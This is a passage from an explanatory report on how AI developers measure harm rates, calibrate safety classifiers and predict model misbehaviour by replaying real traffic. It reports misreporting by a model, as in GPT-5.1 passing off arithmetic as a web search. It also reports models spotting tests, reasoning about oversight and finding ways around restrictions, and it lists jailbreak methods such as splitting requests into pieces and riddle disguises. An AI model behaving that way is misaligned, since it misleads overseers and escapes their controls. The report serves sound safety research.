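| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 999,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 950 | 950 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 10 |
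| Share of flags that are right | 8.7% | 99% |

The filter's accuracy on each class is the same in both columns, but harmless requests are so common in real traffic that even a 1% error rate on them produces more than ten false alarms for every correct flag. For half of its flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%. The balanced test couldn't measure such a low rate reliably, because the filter would raise only about one false alarm during the test.

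*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives an example of this problem. It used a classifier to find harmful documents in training text and then audited the results. Of 975 documents the classifier had rated severely harmful, the audit confirmed only 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign. The false alarms included safety data sheets, source code and records of who owns a web address.

The rate of harm is itself hard to measure. The filter in the example flags 1.09% of requests, eleven times the true rate of harm. If a developer knows the share of requests flagged, $f$, the share of harmful requests caught, $r$, and the false-alarm rate, $a$, the true rate is

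$$\pi=\frac{f-a}{r-a}.$$

This gives 0.1% in the example, but a small error in $a$ can change the estimate a lot. A developer who thinks the false-alarm rate is 0.9% instead of 1% will estimate the rate of harm at 0.21%, more than twice the true figure. People therefore have to check a sample of real requests, including some that the filter didn't flag.

Public chat logs give only a rough idea of how often users of a particular service send toxic messages. According to *ShareChat* (2025), 2.9% of user messages in its own collection are toxic, compared with 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6.05% in WildChat, a log of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. These figures come from automatic tools, so they include false alarms and omit whatever the tools missed.

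### Correcting the scores of a rebalanced classifier

A classifier that learns from balanced data treats harm as far more common than it is. If its scores are accurate for that data, a score of 0.9 means that nine in ten training requests with that score were harmful. Bayes' rule shows how to adjust the score for deployment. For a request $x$, the odds of harm are

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid x)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid\text{harmful})}{P(x\mid\text{harmless})}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi},$$

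where $\pi$ is the share of all requests that are harmful. If rebalancing changed only the shares of the two classes, the first ratio on the right is the same in training and deployment, and only the last factor needs to change. Writing $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for the log-odds, the corrected score $s'$ satisfies

$$\operatorname{logit}(s')=\operatorname{logit}(s)+\operatorname{logit}(\pi_{\text{deployment}})-\operatorname{logit}(\pi_{\text{training}}).$$

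Suppose 50% of requests are harmful in training and 0.1% in deployment. A score of 0.9, which has log-odds of 2.20, can be corrected for this difference by adding the log-odds of the deployment rate (−6.91) and subtracting those of the training rate (0). The result is −4.71, a probability of about 0.009. At that probability, refusing is worthwhile only if complying with a harmful request is at least 111 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. A request is more likely to be harmful than harmless only if its original score is above 0.999.

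The correction adds the same amount to the log-odds of every score, so it doesn't change how the classifier ranks requests. A developer can therefore train on rebalanced data to cover the rare cases and use deployment data to calibrate the scores.

The correction fails if rebalancing also changed the mix of cases within a class. In the uniform set of four regions described at the start, half of the requests with alarming wording are harmful, and so are half of the others. A classifier that uses only the wording would therefore give every request a score of 0.5. About 1% of real requests are harmful, so the correction lowers every score to 0.01. In real traffic, however, 0.9% of requests are alarming and harmful, while 3% are alarming but harmless. This means that 23% of alarming requests are harmful, compared with only 0.1% of the others.

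Real training sets often change the mix within a class in this way. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier trained on 1.26 million records, 35% of them harmful. About three-quarters of the harmless records are close to the boundary with harm, a much larger share than in ordinary traffic. The training set in *SafeThinker* (2026) is about 45% harmful, but its harmless examples are general instructions and conversations. The simple correction would be nearly the same for both classifiers, although their harmless examples are very different.

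One solution is to train the classifier to predict all four regions. The developer multiplies each region's predicted probability by the ratio of the region's share of deployment to its share of the training data, rescales the results to add up to one, and adds the probabilities of the two harmful regions. In the example, this gives the correct 23% and 0.1%. The method still fails if the requests within a region change.

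Both corrections also assume that the original scores are accurate probabilities. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) cites earlier findings that safety monitors' scores are poorly calibrated when the data change. Karne instead sets each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flags 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat. This limits false alarms without calibrated scores or an estimate of how common harm is, but the harmless prompts must resemble those in deployment.

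### Training on a list and checking on traffic

Anthropic has built filters that combine broad coverage with checks on real traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a list of permitted and restricted subjects about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They call this list a constitution, but it is separate from the document that describes Claude's character. A language model without safety training wrote requests and replies on the listed subjects. To vary these, the researchers translated and paraphrased them and added known jailbreak techniques. They also included ordinary harmless text, none of it from production traffic.

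In tests, an estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break the first version, and none found a single method that got detailed answers to all ten target questions. But that version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, which made it unusable.

To reduce these refusals, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of harmless subjects, made the training data more varied and reset the thresholds using WildChat and a test of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A version of the classifiers for chemical weapons blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from its training data, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

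Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) later redesigned the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A low-compute detector inside the protected model checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. They ran the new system in the background on real Claude traffic for a month. The detector sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the larger classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05%.

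| Version | Subjects restricted | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first version | All four kinds of weapon | About 44% |
| 2025, improved method | All four kinds of weapon | About 1.74% |
| 2025, improved method | Chemical weapons | 0.38 points more than without it |
| 2026, older design rebuilt | All four kinds of weapon | 0.073% |
| 2026, final design | All four kinds of weapon | 0.050% |

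The fall from 44% to 1.74% is the fairest measure of the early improvements because both versions restrict the same subjects. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but the older design refused only 0.073% when they rebuilt it, so most of that reduction must come from something other than the new design. The final design also seems harder to break. Attackers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the rebuilt older design, but a rate based on one discovery is very uncertain.

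Refusal rates on public conversations predicted those on production traffic fairly well. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On production traffic, they refused 0.073% and 0.038%.

A model that refuses 0.05% of requests refuses 500 per million. If only ten requests in a million were genuine attempts to get dangerous information, at least 98% of those refusals would be mistakes.

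These results support using broad synthetic data for training and real traffic for checking. Neither team compared training data with and without real traffic, so the results don't show that real traffic should be left out. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data more like production traffic could produce better classifiers. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) recommends testing detectors trained on synthetic data on real harmful content before deployment, because the detectors may learn quirks of the synthetic text.

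### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Developers can also use real traffic to test a model before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with earlier OpenAI models, removed identifying details and cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and another model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

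OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares replayed user conversations with OpenAI's existing tests, which use real prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. Both test sets came from real users, but only the replayed conversations kept the proportions of ordinary use. In 13 cases, a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release. The replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the existing tests in seven. The replay's predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

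For GPT-5.4, replay was about as accurate overall as simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many of the rates had barely changed. For the 11 rates that did change substantially, replay's forecast was closer on eight.

Replay can also reveal failures that nobody had listed. GPT-5.1 used its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting the action as a search, which Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking. An automated review of replayed conversations would have found this before release. But Williams and colleagues later predicted that GPT-5.4 would do the same thing 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test software and the live system, so even real conversations can give misleading results if the rest of the test isn't realistic.

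Outside researchers can use WildChat instead of private logs, but the predictions are less accurate, with an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI traffic. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found errors about 37 times larger for the six types of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents than for the other types. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations from before agents were common.

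### When a model recognizes the test

A model may behave differently if it recognizes a test, and OpenAI reports that this has already influenced alignment test results. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 respond to real conversations, replayed ones and several standard tests. They then asked separate copies of the model whether each exchange was a test and whether the reasoning in it considered how others might be checking the model.

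| Source | Judged to be a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 29% |
| AIME, a maths competition | 99.9% | 1.5% |

When asked, the model could identify almost every standard test as a test, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It rarely classified ordinary conversations as tests, and replaying them didn't make it do so more often. Avoiding such clues is a major advantage of using real traffic, because a developer who writes a test from scratch may not know which details reveal that it is a test.

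However, the model's ability to recognize a test doesn't prove that it behaved differently. Ordinary conversations also give a model few opportunities to do serious harm, so developers still need artificial tests of dangerous situations, even if the model is more likely to recognize them as tests.

### When past traffic is a poor guide

Attackers change their methods when a defence blocks them. After the first Constitutional Classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues found attacks that split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and had the model put them back together. Other attacks had the model disguise its answer as a riddle or replace the names of chemicals. A dataset that mirrored traffic from before the defence would contain few such attacks, because attackers had little reason to use them yet.

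Frequent updates can help a filter keep up with new attacks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) uses ten months of dated prompts to test a detector that learned from human labels in the first month and from its own labels after that. This detector performed as well as one trained on human labels for the whole period. But a detector can't use its own labels to learn to catch an attack that it consistently labels harmless, so the paper adds a second method, which separates the reusable part of a suspicious prompt from the harmful request and tests whether that part makes a model produce harmful replies to other requests.

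People can also use a new model differently from earlier ones, and the model itself can act differently. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for long periods. During limited use inside the company, it sometimes found ways around restrictions where earlier models had given up. OpenAI's existing tests hadn't captured these failures. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and found that improvements on those tests made the model safer in use. Releasing the model to a small group under close monitoring therefore produced deployment data that logs from earlier models could not have contained.

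The worst failures may be too rare to appear in a log. OpenAI says its replay method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. In a service with a billion conversations a day, it would happen about 100 times a day.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from situations where serious failures are likely and then correcting for the extra sampling. Suppose an agent has access to sensitive files in 1% of conversations, and a failure occurs in about one in 100,000 of those and never in the rest. A random sample of a million conversations would contain 0.1 such failures on average, but a million conversations with access to sensitive files would contain ten. Multiplying the failure rate in the second sample by 1%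 gives the rate for all conversations, but that 1% has to come from deployment data.

A failure can also be rare because a model only occasionally gives a harmful reply to a particular request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of such a reply without generating an enormous number of ordinary ones. Neither approach helps if nobody has thought of the dangerous situation or request and it hasn't yet occurred.

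Privacy limits which conversations a developer can study. The ChatGPT data in Williams and colleagues' main experiments excluded users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. It also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, requests made through other companies' software, and conversations with attached files. The remaining sample could mirror consumer chats well and still be a poor guide to how businesses use the same model.

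Keeping logs can also change what people are willing to send. In June 2026, Anthropic required users of Claude Fable 5 to let the company keep their prompts and the model's replies for 30 days. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, some independent evaluators withheld their private test questions because of this policy. Companies may likewise withhold confidential documents, and the logs would then contain too few of the cases where a leak would cause the most harm.
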